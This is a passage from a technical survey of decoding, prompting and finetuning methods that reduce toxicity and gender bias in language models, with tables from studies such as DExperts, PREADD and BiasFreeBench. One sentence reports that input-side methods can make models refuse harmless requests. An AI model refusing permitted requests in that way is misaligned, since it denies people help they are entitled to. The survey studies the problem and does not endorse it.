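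Both methods have one advantage in this comparison because the LTLA classifier was trained on Perspective API scores, following the TRACE procedure, and the same API scored the results. Neither paper compares its method with RAD, which reached a lower toxicity probability on the same benchmark (0.5% at β = 100), though RAD's evaluation used an earlier version of the API and different sampling.

TRACE also cut the toxicity probability of Google's Gemma 2B from 23% to 2%, while perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.7. DPO lowered toxicity probability only to 6% and made the text less varied, although a GPT-4o mini judge rated DPO's text as more fluent (3.94 compared with 3.72 out of 5). When Weng and colleagues trained the hidden Markov model on 1 million texts instead of 10 million, toxicity probability was 3%, so the smaller set gives most of the benefit.

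Most tests in this field stop after 20 tokens, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested LTLA on texts of 1,000 tokens, looking 128 tokens ahead. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity did not rise. LTLA helped less when Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 2B described images from a collection of hateful memes. It lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered it to 0.224. LTLA also raised perplexity from 2.4 to 3.6.

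This approach combines two aims more easily than learned prefixes do, because the program can multiply the classifiers' probabilities. Weng and colleagues made GPT-2 write text that was both political and non-toxic, and each classifier worked about as well as it did alone. They did not try to reduce toxicity and social bias together.

A model can also look ahead by planning the continuation before writing it. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), the model generates a plan as a list of numbers, and a small classifier steers the plan away from toxicity. On 1,000 neutral prompts, this gave a better balance of toxicity and fluency than DExperts, a method that subtracts the scores a toxic model gives each possible next word.

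### Rejecting whole outputs

Classifiers are most reliable on finished text, so in *rejection sampling* the model writes several complete outputs and the program keeps one that the classifier accepts. The classifier doesn't have to predict how an unfinished output will continue. The base model writes every output without interference, so the method should do little harm to fluency.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this at DeepMind on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped as soon as one had a toxicity score below 0.01. If none did, the program returned the one with the lowest score. They used their own classifier for the selection and Perspective API only for the evaluation. The table also shows a version of the model that they trained from scratch on the least toxic 22% of the documents:

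| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Training on filtered documents | 17% | 41% |
| Rejection sampling | 5% | 31% |
| Filtered documents and rejection sampling | 1% | 8% |

Rejection sampling did better than either of the other methods alone, but it left far more toxicity after toxic prompts. This is because all K candidates are toxic with probability q^K, where q is the share of the model's outputs that are toxic. For q = 0.14 and K = 4, this probability is 0.04%. For q = 0.9 it is 66%, and the model would have to generate 44 candidates to bring it below 1%. Filtering the training documents helps because it lowers q.

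Reweighting works better on such prompts because it can correct each word before the next one builds on it. If every word has a 10% chance of being an insult, only 12% of 20-word texts are clean, and rejection sampling with four attempts produces at least one clean text 40% of the time. If a classifier gives insults a score of 0.1 and other words 0.9, reweighting at w = 1 lowers the chance of an insult to 1.2% per word, and 78% of texts are clean at the first attempt. This assumes that the classifier detects insults as they appear and that a natural alternative is available for each one.

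*Generating Reading Comprehension Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications* (2025) describes a system that combines the two approaches. It adjusts the logits of selected words, generates three versions of a text, and keeps the one that GeDi's toxicity classifier rates as least toxic.

Chat services can use an output classifier more simply, as a gate. The classifier scores the answer, and if the score is too high, the service withholds the answer, replaces it with a refusal or has the model try again. Only the last of these is rejection sampling. A gate runs the classifier once if the first answer is acceptable, whereas choosing the best of four answers always takes four runs. But if the service shows words as the model writes them, the classifier has to score unfinished text, and the user may have read part of a toxic answer before the service stops it.

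## Steering away from a toxic or biased version of the model

GeDi runs a small language model twice, once with a "toxic" label and once with a "non-toxic" one, and turns the two results into a classifier. A simpler method subtracts one set of logits from the other and adds the difference to the base model's logits. The subtracted logits come from the *anti-expert*, which can be a model finetuned on toxic text or the base model itself with a prefix that provokes such text.

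### Subtracting a toxic model

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses three models. The base model stays as it is. The anti-expert is a copy of GPT-2 finetuned on toxic online comments, and the expert is a copy finetuned on non-toxic ones. All three process the text so far, and the program computes

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

where α is the strength. Here is an example for "You are such an", with α = 1:

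| Next word | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| optimist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| artist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

"Idiot" loses three points because the anti-expert's logit for it is three points higher than the expert's. The rule also changes the relative probabilities of the harmless words. "Artist" becomes as likely as "optimist", and at α = 2 it would be much more likely, at 0.73 to 0.27.

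The rule multiplies each word's base probability by (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. With α = 2 and non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Human raters found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. They judged it less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, but most single continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless anyway.

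The expert does little by itself to reduce toxicity. Toxicity probability was still 46.4% when the expert alone generated the text. Replacing the expert with the base model, so that only the anti-expert was subtracted, gave 19.1%, though the text was less fluent and less varied. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the toxic comments.

The two extra models can be small. With experts built on the smallest GPT-2, toxicity probability was 11.8%. Training on about 650 comments for three minutes was enough to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level. The method also reduced toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1% on a small GPT-3 model. Liu and colleagues could access that model only through OpenAI's service, which returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

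### Describing the unwanted text in words

A large enough model can act as its own anti-expert if a prefix prompts it to write the unwanted text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, first checked whether models recognise such text. They showed GPT-2 a passage, asked whether the passage contained something unwanted, such as a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest was right 73% of the time, and an 11-billion-parameter model from Google was right 87% of the time.

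Their method, self-debiasing, runs the model twice for each token. One run sees the ordinary context. The other sees the same context after a sentence such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". If this description makes a word more likely, the program lowers the word's probability:

new p(word) ∝ p(word) × exp(−λ × [p(word | description) − p(word)])

The program doesn't change the weight of words that the description makes less likely. Suppose "artist", "optimist" and "idiot" have probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the description changes them to 0.52, 0.18 and 0.30. With λ = 10, the program multiplies the weight of "idiot" by exp(−1.6), or about 0.20. After rescaling, "idiot" has a probability of 0.03. "Artist" is still 2.7 times as likely as "optimist", whereas DExperts can change the ratio between such words.

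The rule depends on the absolute difference between the probabilities, so it is weak against rare insults. A slur whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes ten times as likely, but with λ = 10 the rule lowers its weight by only 9%.

On 1,225 prompts that provoke very toxic text, self-debiasing reduced the share of toxic continuations from the largest GPT-2 from 61.1% to 45.7% with λ = 10 and to 29.5% with λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 with λ = 10 and to 21.4 with λ = 100. In a smaller sample, people judged 39% of the ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 20% of the self-debiased ones (λ = 100), which they also rated slightly more fluent.

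To reduce social bias, Schick and colleagues described the unwanted text as discriminating against people because of, for example, their religion. RoBERTa's overall CrowS-Pairs score improved from 65.5 to 58.8, but all three models they tested got worse on sexual orientation. They suggest this is because both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory. In one pair, the first sentence calls gay men untrustworthy and the second says the same of straight men, so the description fits both. The method also requires another run of the model for each additional kind of unwanted text.

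### PREADD's tests on toxicity and pronouns

*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) applies the subtraction to log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant:

new score = ln p(word | context) + α × [ln p(word | prefix, context) − ln p(word | context)]

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a negative α steers away from the prefix. At α = −1, each word's weight is its ordinary probability squared, divided by its probability with the prefix. In the example above, "idiot" gets 0.14² / 0.30, or 0.065, which becomes 0.06 after rescaling. Steering away in this way is the same as using DExperts with the prefixed model as the anti-expert and no expert.

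Pei and colleagues tested the method on OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, using 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 1,000 most toxic ones. One version uses a fixed prefix, which describes the text that follows as containing stereotypes, threats, sexual content or profanity. Another version chooses a prefix for each prompt by finding the most similar sentence in a set of 1,000 very toxic ones. The negative instruction is the fixed prefix with "not" added.

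| Method | Average toxicity, random prompts | Average toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.152 | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| Negative instruction | 0.200 | 0.441 | 66.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 26.6 |
| PREADD, fixed prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| PREADD, chosen prefix | 0.122 | 0.326 | 75.5 |

On toxic prompts, both versions of PREADD did clearly better than FUDGE, even though FUDGE's classifier was trained on almost all of the dataset's toxicity labels. On random prompts, PREADD and FUDGE did not differ significantly. FUDGE's low perplexity can't be compared with that of the other methods, because FUDGE sampled only from the 100 most likely words and the others sampled from the whole vocabulary. Human raters judged 44% of PREADD's continuations of toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 56% of the base model's.

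The bias test used WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in 40 occupations. Pei and colleagues cut 792 sentences just before a pronoun and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5. The average distance was 0.201 for both the base model and FUDGE, whose classifier had only 792 training examples. The instruction "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes" raised it to 0.254. Subtracting the effect of the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes" lowered it to 0.157.

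The results for individual occupations are less even. These are probabilities of a female pronoun:

| Occupation | OPT-6.7B | Negative instruction | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 10.5% | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Farmer | 20.5% | 7.8% | 43.5% |
| Mechanic | 27.6% | 11.0% | 51.4% |
| Supervisor | 55.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| Average of all 40 | 37.0% | 30.1% | 44.2% |

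PREADD made female pronouns more likely in general, which reduced the bias for occupations where the model favoured "he". In the ten occupations where the model already favoured "she", the average distance from an even split (0.5) grew from 0.14 to 0.17, and only cashiers moved closer to 0.5. A method that simply raised the probability of "she" for every occupation would produce a similar pattern.

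### Why a negative instruction can fail

Asking a base model not to be rude can make its text ruder, since such requests may well appear near insults in its training data. Schick and colleagues add that a negative instruction affects almost every word, because it makes text on unrelated subjects less likely. Language models of that time also often handled negation badly.

The WinoBias figures fit this explanation. PREADD's rule implies that the prefix announcing stereotypes lowered the probability of a female pronoun for farmers from 20.5% to roughly 8%. The instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 7.8%. For mechanics, the probabilities with these two prefixes were about 12% and 11%. The word "not" made hardly any difference, and both prefixes made the model write "he" more often. PREADD subtracts the first prefix's effect, which makes "she" more likely and so reduces the bias. For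 nurses, that prefix barely changed the probability, so there was almost nothing to subtract.

Negative instructions can help, even with base models. On GPT-J, an open model of similar size, the same instruction reduced gender bias from 0.252 to 0.219, though PREADD reduced it more, to 0.146.

Newer methods also use an instruction for the wanted behaviour. ROSE contrasts a pair of opposite prompts, and *Beyond Tokens* places it in the same family as DExperts. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that change the input tended to reduce unsafe behaviour, but they could increase bias and make models refuse harmless requests. Methods that act on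 the output, several of which use subtraction, made models modestly safer and more truthful with little loss of usefulness. Only two of the 27 papers they reviewed presented methods designed to reduce bias, and both methods change the model's internal activations.

### Learned prefixes and prefixes for each input

A developer with toxic examples can train the anti-expert prefix instead of writing it. DetoxiGen, which Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, uses prompt tuning to learn 100 vectors that make the frozen base model write toxic comments. It needs no non-toxic examples. The program then subtracts probabilities, not logits:

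new p(word) ∝ p(word) + α × [p(word) − p(word | toxic prefix)]

The method sets negative results to zero and values above 1 to 1. At the recommended α = 5, it works almost like a filter, because it removes every word that the toxic prefix makes at least 1.2 times as likely. For example, "idiot" has a probability of 0.14 without the prefix and 0.30 with it, so its result is 0.14 − 5 × (0.30 − 0.14) = −0.66, and the word is removed.

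On GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 11.5%, slightly below DExperts' 12.8%, and perplexity rose only to 27.5. On a validation set, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered toxicity probability from 17.2% to 11.5%, but raising α further to 9 lowered toxicity probability only to 10.8%. The second drop is small, as expected of a filter, because raising α from 5 to 9 moves the cut-off only from 1.2 to 1.11.

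DetoxiGen worked best when the toxic prefix belonged to the same model that wrote the text, and worst when it belonged to the model most different in size. DExperts worked well with small experts, probably because its expert and anti-expert are the same size, so their shared errors mostly cancel. When DetoxiGen subtracts a small model from a large one, the difference between their abilities remains.

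Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, choose prefixes for each input. Their method, FGDILP, has four steps:

1. The model writes several continuations of the prompt.
2. It rates each one using Schick and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. The most typical example of each kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult, becomes a negative prefix, and the least toxic continuation becomes the positive prefix.
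3. The program runs the prompt after each prefix and, in every attention layer, subtracts the positive result from each negative one. It merges these differences into one vector, keeping mainly large values whose signs agree.
4. It subtracts this vector from the attention results for the original prompt.

The subtraction therefore happens inside the model, before it computes any logits. With toxic prompts, FGDILP lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 85.8% to 51.9%, while perplexity rose from 13.0 to 22.9. Self-debiasing lowered toxicity probability only to 81.6% in this test, which counts the worst of 25 continuations. DExperts did better than FGDILP on both measures (45.6% and 14.8), but it needs labelled comments and two more models. In a separate test, six random negative prefixes lowered toxicity probability from 91% to 58%, and carefully selected ones lowered it to 52%.

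Yi and colleagues also tested answers to provocative questions, where a short "yes" can be hateful. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the toxicity probability of the answers alone fell from 32.1% to 10.0%. But when a safety classifier rated each answer together with its question, the share of toxic cases rose from 27.6% to 28.8%, so removing rude words did not stop the model from agreeing with hateful questions.

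### Contrasting layers within one model

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs neither a second model nor a prefix. The final step that turns a model's internal state into word probabilities also works on the state after an earlier layer, so every layer can supply a distribution. DSCD uses four of them:

- The final layer gives the model's usual prediction.
- The "toxic layer" is the one whose internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
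- The "safety layer" is the one whose prediction for the next word differs most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination layer" is the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

The new score of a word is

ln [p(final) / (p(hallucination) − p(safety) + p(toxic))]

and only words with a fairly high probability in the final layer are candidates. As written, the denominator can be negative, in which case the logarithm does not exist, so a program needs an extra rule for such words. The labels are also generous. Nothing in the selection checks that the safety layer favours safe words, only that it disagrees with the toxic one.

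On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2 7B. A faster version of DSCD, which fixes the toxic layer in advance, reached 62.1% and 56.3%. These gains are modest. A method that edits the model's weights reached 95.2% on Llama 2, and adding DSCD to it gave 98.8%, though the text became less fluent. These tests measure harmful answers in general, so they don't show how well DSCD removes insults from ordinary text.

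### Where subtraction breaks down

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to improve ordinary writing. This can favor a very unlikely token, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In one context, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one. Its probability was about 37,500 times higher in the large model, so it scored higher than any sensible continuation.

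DExperts and PREADD keep the base model's own probability in the formula, which helps at low strength. If a base model and an anti-expert gave a token these two probabilities, subtracting at strength 1 would raise its weight from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.0001. At strength 2 its weight would be 4, while a normal word on which the models agree can't have a weight above 1. Pei and colleagues saw text degrade at high strengths. With toxic prompts, going from α = −1 to −5 lowered PREADD's average toxicity from 0.299 to 0.213 but raised perplexity from 69 to 198. Its gender bias was lowest at α = −1.5 and rose again at higher strengths.

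The usual remedy is to discard unlikely words first. Li and colleagues keep only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability in the large model. DExperts and DetoxiGen apply nucleus sampling to the base model before they subtract. Discarding words also limits what these methods can correct. If an insult has 95% of the probability after a hostile prompt, a nucleus with a cutoff of 0.9 contains only the insult, so subtraction cannot remove it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead lowers the probability of only the words on which a base model and a small toxic model differ most, and adjusts the strength at each step. It uses this decoding method to rewrite toxic training data.

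Subtraction can also suppress harmless words that are common in the anti-expert's training text. A model trained on toxic comments learns the general style of comments as well as the insults. Suppose "you" has a logit of 1 in the base model and 3 in the anti-expert, because comments often address someone. Without an expert, strength 1 gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so "you" becomes much rarer. An expert trained on polite comments would also have a logit of about 3, and the two would cancel, leaving the logit at about 1. This is why Liu and colleagues trained both models on the same kind of text, and it probably explains much of the loss of fluency in the version without an expert.

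Methods that remove bias by comparing two contexts face a similar problem. *COFT* (2026) combines the logits for a prompt with those for a copy that hides the person's social group, and reports less bias while keeping most task performance. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) runs a question with and without a context that invites a stereotype, and subtracts γ times the difference. At γ = 1, the context affects only which words are candidates. If the context mentioned that the nurse was a man, the model would lose that information along with the stereotype.

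## Side-by-side experiments and running costs

Most of the results so far come from studies in which the developers of a new method chose the baselines, model, prompts and sampling settings. A few studies have run methods from several families on the same model. These are the best evidence on how the families compare, although none treated every method alike.

### Training, control tokens and PPLM on GPT-2

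In 2020, Gehman and colleagues compared five ways of detoxifying GPT-2: training on clean documents, a "non-toxic" control token, PPLM, and two simple changes to decoding. One of these changes sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. The other learns how strongly each word in the vocabulary is associated with toxic text and shifts the word's logit accordingly, by the same amount in every context.

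| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% | 33% | 18.0 |
| Training on clean documents | 23% | 59% | 9% | 18.6 |
| Control token | 44% | 84% | 26% | 18.9 |
| Banned words | 43% | 81% | 27% | – |
| Shifted logits | 39% | 80% | 31% | 19.0 |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% | 5% | – |

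Training on clean documents halved toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and raised perplexity by only 3%. The control token needed about as much training and achieved very little. These results don't cleanly compare the two mechanisms, because the first method used the cleanest 2% of documents, while the second used a random sample, in which toxic documents are rare. The labels also applied to whole documents, so a long, polite article with one insult would count as non-toxic and teach the model that insults can follow the non-toxic token.

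Banning words did little because a text can be toxic without containing any of the banned words, as in Wang and colleagues' example, "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". None of the methods was reliable. For 327 of the prompts, every model that Gehman and colleagues tested, corrected or not, produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9.

### Did the sampling flatter PPLM?

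PPLM has the best toxicity figures in the table, but Gehman and colleagues ran it under different conditions. Because it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, they used 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000 and generated 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. The smaller number of continuations gave PPLM fewer chances per prompt to produce toxic text.

The effect of sampling 25 continuations per prompt instead of ten can be estimated from r, the probability that a prompt leads to a clean continuation. Ten continuations are all clean with probability r^10, and 25 with probability r^25, which equals (r^10)^2.5. If every prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's 17% over ten continuations would become 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 37%, over 25. If a few prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, it would stay at 17%. Any other mixture of prompts gives a value in between.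 For toxic prompts, the same reasoning gives a range from 49% to 81%.

Training on clean documents scored 23% and 59%, which are within these ranges, so the study doesn't show which of the two methods reduced toxicity more.

Two other differences make the comparison harder. PPLM ran on the medium-sized GPT-2 and the other methods on the small one, which probably matters little because the two models are about equally toxic without correction. The sampling rule may matter more. PPLM drew only from the ten most likely words at each step, which excluded any insult ranked lower, while the other methods used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9, which often allows far more words. The study did not run uncorrected GPT-2 with PPLM's settings, so some of the improvement may come from the sampling alone. Its conclusion that detoxification did not weaken the model is based on perplexity results that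 omit PPLM.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 on GPT-2 Large, using only non-toxic prompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and used the same nucleus sampling for every method.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Training on clean documents | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.094 |
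| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

Here PPLM had almost no effect on toxicity but made the text less fluent. PPLM was tested on only 1,000 prompts, so the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points, but not a difference of 31 points like the one in the earlier study.

This result may understate how well PPLM works, since the method depends on careful tuning. Liu and colleagues retrained its classifier for the larger model and chose the settings using only twenty prompts. Their step size was ten times that of the earlier study, and large steps can damage the text without making it less toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' test at DeepMind, PPLM lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 25%.

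*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), which proposes a rival method, nevertheless reports the 2020 figures for PPLM instead of rerunning it. A reader of such a table could easily assume that every row comes from the same sampling procedure.

### Finetuning against decoding at 1.3 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of finetuning with guided decoding in their study of Nvidia's models. They measured toxicity on all of RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity on held-out human text and accuracy on nine language tasks.

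| Method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 90% | 10.18 | 54.3% | – |
| Clean web documents | 43% | 79% | 10.40 | 54.7% | none |
| The model's own text | 37% | 77% | 11.19 | 54.4% | none |
| Banned words | 56% | 86% | infinite | 54.3% | none reported |
| Rejection sampling | 39% | 78% | 10.18 | 54.3% | 4× |
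| DExperts | 18% | 47% | 19.87 | 46.2% | 3× |
| Own text and rejection sampling | 21% | 58% | 11.19 | 54.4% | 4× |
| Own text and DExperts | 14% | 40% | 20.21 | 44.9% | 3× |

DExperts reduced toxicity far more than any other single method. Human raters also found its worst continuations less toxic, giving them an average toxicity of 0.28, compared with 0.36 after training on the model's own text.

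It also harmed the model's performance by far the most, almost doubling perplexity and lowering accuracy by 8.1 points. (The paper's text gives the drop in accuracy as 9.4 points, but that is the loss for DExperts combined with finetuning.) By these two measures, the corrected model was slightly worse than an uncorrected one a tenth of its size, which had a perplexity of 17.76 and an accuracy of 46.7%.

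This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' study, where people rated DExperts' text as fluent as GPT-2's, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues evaluated the generated text, which can read well even if a different word would have been more likely. Wang and colleagues measured how well the combined system predicts human-written text and answers questions, both of which depend on the exact probabilities it gives each word. The loss may be acceptable in a program that only suggests the next few words of a message, but it would be a serious problem in a model that also has to answer questions.

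The comparison includes only one strength of DExperts, so the table can't show whether a weaker setting would have beaten finetuning. A weaker setting would have left more toxicity but presumably done less damage.

Combining finetuning with rejection sampling looks like the best compromise. On non-toxic prompts, it matched DExperts' toxicity probability of 11% and kept the base model's accuracy. DExperts was still clearly better on toxic prompts.

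Rejection sampling leaves perplexity and accuracy unchanged by definition, since it only discards finished outputs and doesn't alter the model. The banned-word method's infinite perplexity is also an artefact. The method assigns banned words a probability of zero, so a single one in the test text makes the loss infinite, however good the other predictions are.

Rejection sampling also reduced toxicity less than one would expect. The program made up to four attempts and stopped at the first non-toxic one, so it returned a toxic text only if all four attempts were toxic. For a prompt to have an even chance of yielding at least one toxic text in 25 outputs, about 41% of the model's continuations of it would have to be toxic. Yet the method produced toxic text for 28% of the non-toxic prompts, and it is hard to believe that so many of them lead to toxic continuations that often. Welbl and colleagues,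 who also allowed four attempts, reached 5% on non-toxic prompts. Perhaps the program did not work quite as the paper describes, in which case rejection sampling is more effective than these results suggest.

It may also be faster than its maximum of four attempts suggests. If 5% of outputs are toxic and the program stops at the first clean one, it needs only about 1.05 attempts on average.

### Adapters and prefixes on clean text

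Wang and colleagues also tested whether they needed to retrain the whole model. They trained adapters and prefixes of several sizes on the clean web documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability was 43% after full finetuning, 45% with the best adapter and 48% with the best prefix.

According to the paper, adapters have about twice as many parameters as prefixes of the same nominal size, but this does not explain the gap. A prefix of 512 positions should have about as many parameters as an adapter that compresses each state to 256 numbers, but its toxicity probability was 50%, compared with 46% for the adapter, and its perplexity was slightly higher. Making the prefix longer did not help, and a long prefix slows down generation.

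These prefixes were trained only to imitate clean text. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, a prefix trained by imitation did little to reduce toxicity, while one that also learned from toxic comments cut it by more than half. The result may therefore be due more to the training signal than to the prefix.

Adapters worked better than full finetuning for the largest model, which has 530 billion parameters. After training on the model's own text, adapters gave a toxicity probability of 41%, a perplexity of 7.22 and a task accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 43%, 7.86 and 62.6% for full finetuning. The researchers stopped training the adapters once toxicity had reached a similar level, so the differences in perplexity and accuracy are more informative than the difference in toxicity. With 8.3 billion parameters, the two methods were almost equal.

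### Swapped data, new data and control tokens in dialogue

For gender bias, the earliest comparison across families is by Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*. They finetuned a chatbot on LIGHT, a collection of dialogues between fantasy-game characters such as knights and merchants. Crowdworkers wrote the characters and dialogues, in which 73% of the gendered words were male.

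They tried three remedies:

- **Swapped data.** A program copied each dialogue that contained gendered words and swapped them.
- **New data.** Crowdworkers wrote 507 new dialogues, mostly with female characters, after reading instructions to treat the genders as equal. This added about 6% to the dataset.
- **Control tokens.** Each reply got one of four labels, depending on whether it contained any female words and any male words.

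A fourth model combined all three. The tests compared each model's replies with the ones people wrote at the same point in the dialogue. F1 measures how many words the two replies share.

| Model | Gendered words where people used none | Male share where people used only female words | Male share where people used both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 0% | 50.7% | – |
| Original data | 2.4% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 11.4 |
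| Swapped data | 0.9% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 11.6 |
| New data | 2.8% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 10.4 |
| Control tokens | 0.1% | 2.7% | 45.9% | 11.4 |
| All three | 0.1% | 7.1% | 50.9% | 12.0 |

The male share is the percentage of gendered words that are male. In one dialogue, the original model's output introduced the speaker as Abigail, the king of this kingdom.

The two models with control tokens have a large advantage in this test because the program gave them the right label for each reply. For example, when the human reply contained only female words, the models received the label for "female words only". A real chatbot would not have this information, so the figures of 2.7% and 7.1% show that the model's output matches its label, but are weak evidence of how fair it would be in use.

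A fairer test keeps one label for the whole conversation. With the label for "no gendered words", the combined model used hardly any, and its F1 was 11.6, slightly above the original model's. With the label for "both", about half of the gendered words were male, as intended, but nearly one word in ten was gendered, compared with 6.7% in human replies that mentioned both genders. F1 dropped to 9.8. An operator who relies on labels alone would therefore have to choose between a chatbot that avoids gendered words and one that uses them more often than people do.

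Among the methods that needed no such hint, swapping was clearly the best. The new dialogues lowered F1 and, in replies where people had mentioned both genders, increased the male share, although Dinan and colleagues write that each of their methods improved on the original model in all three measures. Perhaps 507 dialogues were too few. Good new data are also hard to get. When asked for diverse characters that avoid stereotypes, the crowdworkers still created three times as many men as women, and the researchers discarded the male characters.

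People compared conversations from the original model with those from the combined model with the "no gendered words" label. They found the speaker's gender significantly harder to guess in the combined model's conversations, and rated the two models as equally engaging. A classifier marked 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% of the original model's and 13.0% of human replies. People did not rate the separate methods, so it is unclear which of them, if any, would have made the chatbot less engaging.

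### Prompts against finetuning for job advertisements

In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) compared two methods that an ordinary OpenAI customer could use, prompting and finetuning. They had GPT-3 write advertisements for 15 jobs. Nine prompts were neutral, and another nine asked for fairness, for example by requesting "an unbiased job ad" or mentioning diversity in hiring. They also finetuned GPT-3 on real advertisements from a British website, using all of them, the least biased tenth for each job, or the most biased tenth.

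The bias score is the average frequency of four kinds of words that earlier research associates with men, including superlatives. Three people judged whether each of 30 sampled advertisements was real.

| Method | Change in bias | Advertisements judged real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, neutral prompts | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3, fairness prompts | −1.3% | 3% |
| Finetuned on all real advertisements | −17.1% | 95% |
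| Finetuned on the least biased tenth | −41.8% | 100% |
| Finetuned on the most biased tenth | +9.0% | 90% |
| Real advertisements | −15.4% | 100% |

The fairness prompts made almost no difference, while finetuning on only 127 advertisements worked well. Part of this improvement came from training on real advertisements, regardless of how fair they were. Real advertisements already scored 15% lower for bias than GPT-3's, and training on all of them brought GPT-3 to about the same level. Training on only the least biased ones lowered the score by another 30% from that level.

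The main weakness is that the same bias score selected the training examples and judged the results. Finetuning on texts with few words from a list should produce texts that also contain few of them. The score counts only words associated with men, so an advertisement for a nurse could be full of words that put men off and still do well. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and call for tests with independent measures. They did not test whether more women or men would apply.

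The result may understate how well prompting can work. It is an average over nine simple prompts, and the least biased advertisements came from one that began "We are focused on hiring minority groups". GPT-3 was also much worse at following instructions than current models, and sometimes copied the prompt into the advertisement. By contrast, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which proposes a steering method, tunes its prompt for reducing toxicity. It starts from "Do not generate toxic content", then tries lists of strict rules, and keeps whichever version gives the least toxic text that is still coherent on separate examples.

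When Borchers and colleagues combined the two methods by giving fairness prompts to a finetuned model, both bias and realism got worse. They do not explain why, but the fairness prompts may have differed too much from the prompts used in finetuning.

### Instruction-tuned models

With newer models, the ranking of prompting and training methods can reverse. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods on six open chat and reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also tested the prompting methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

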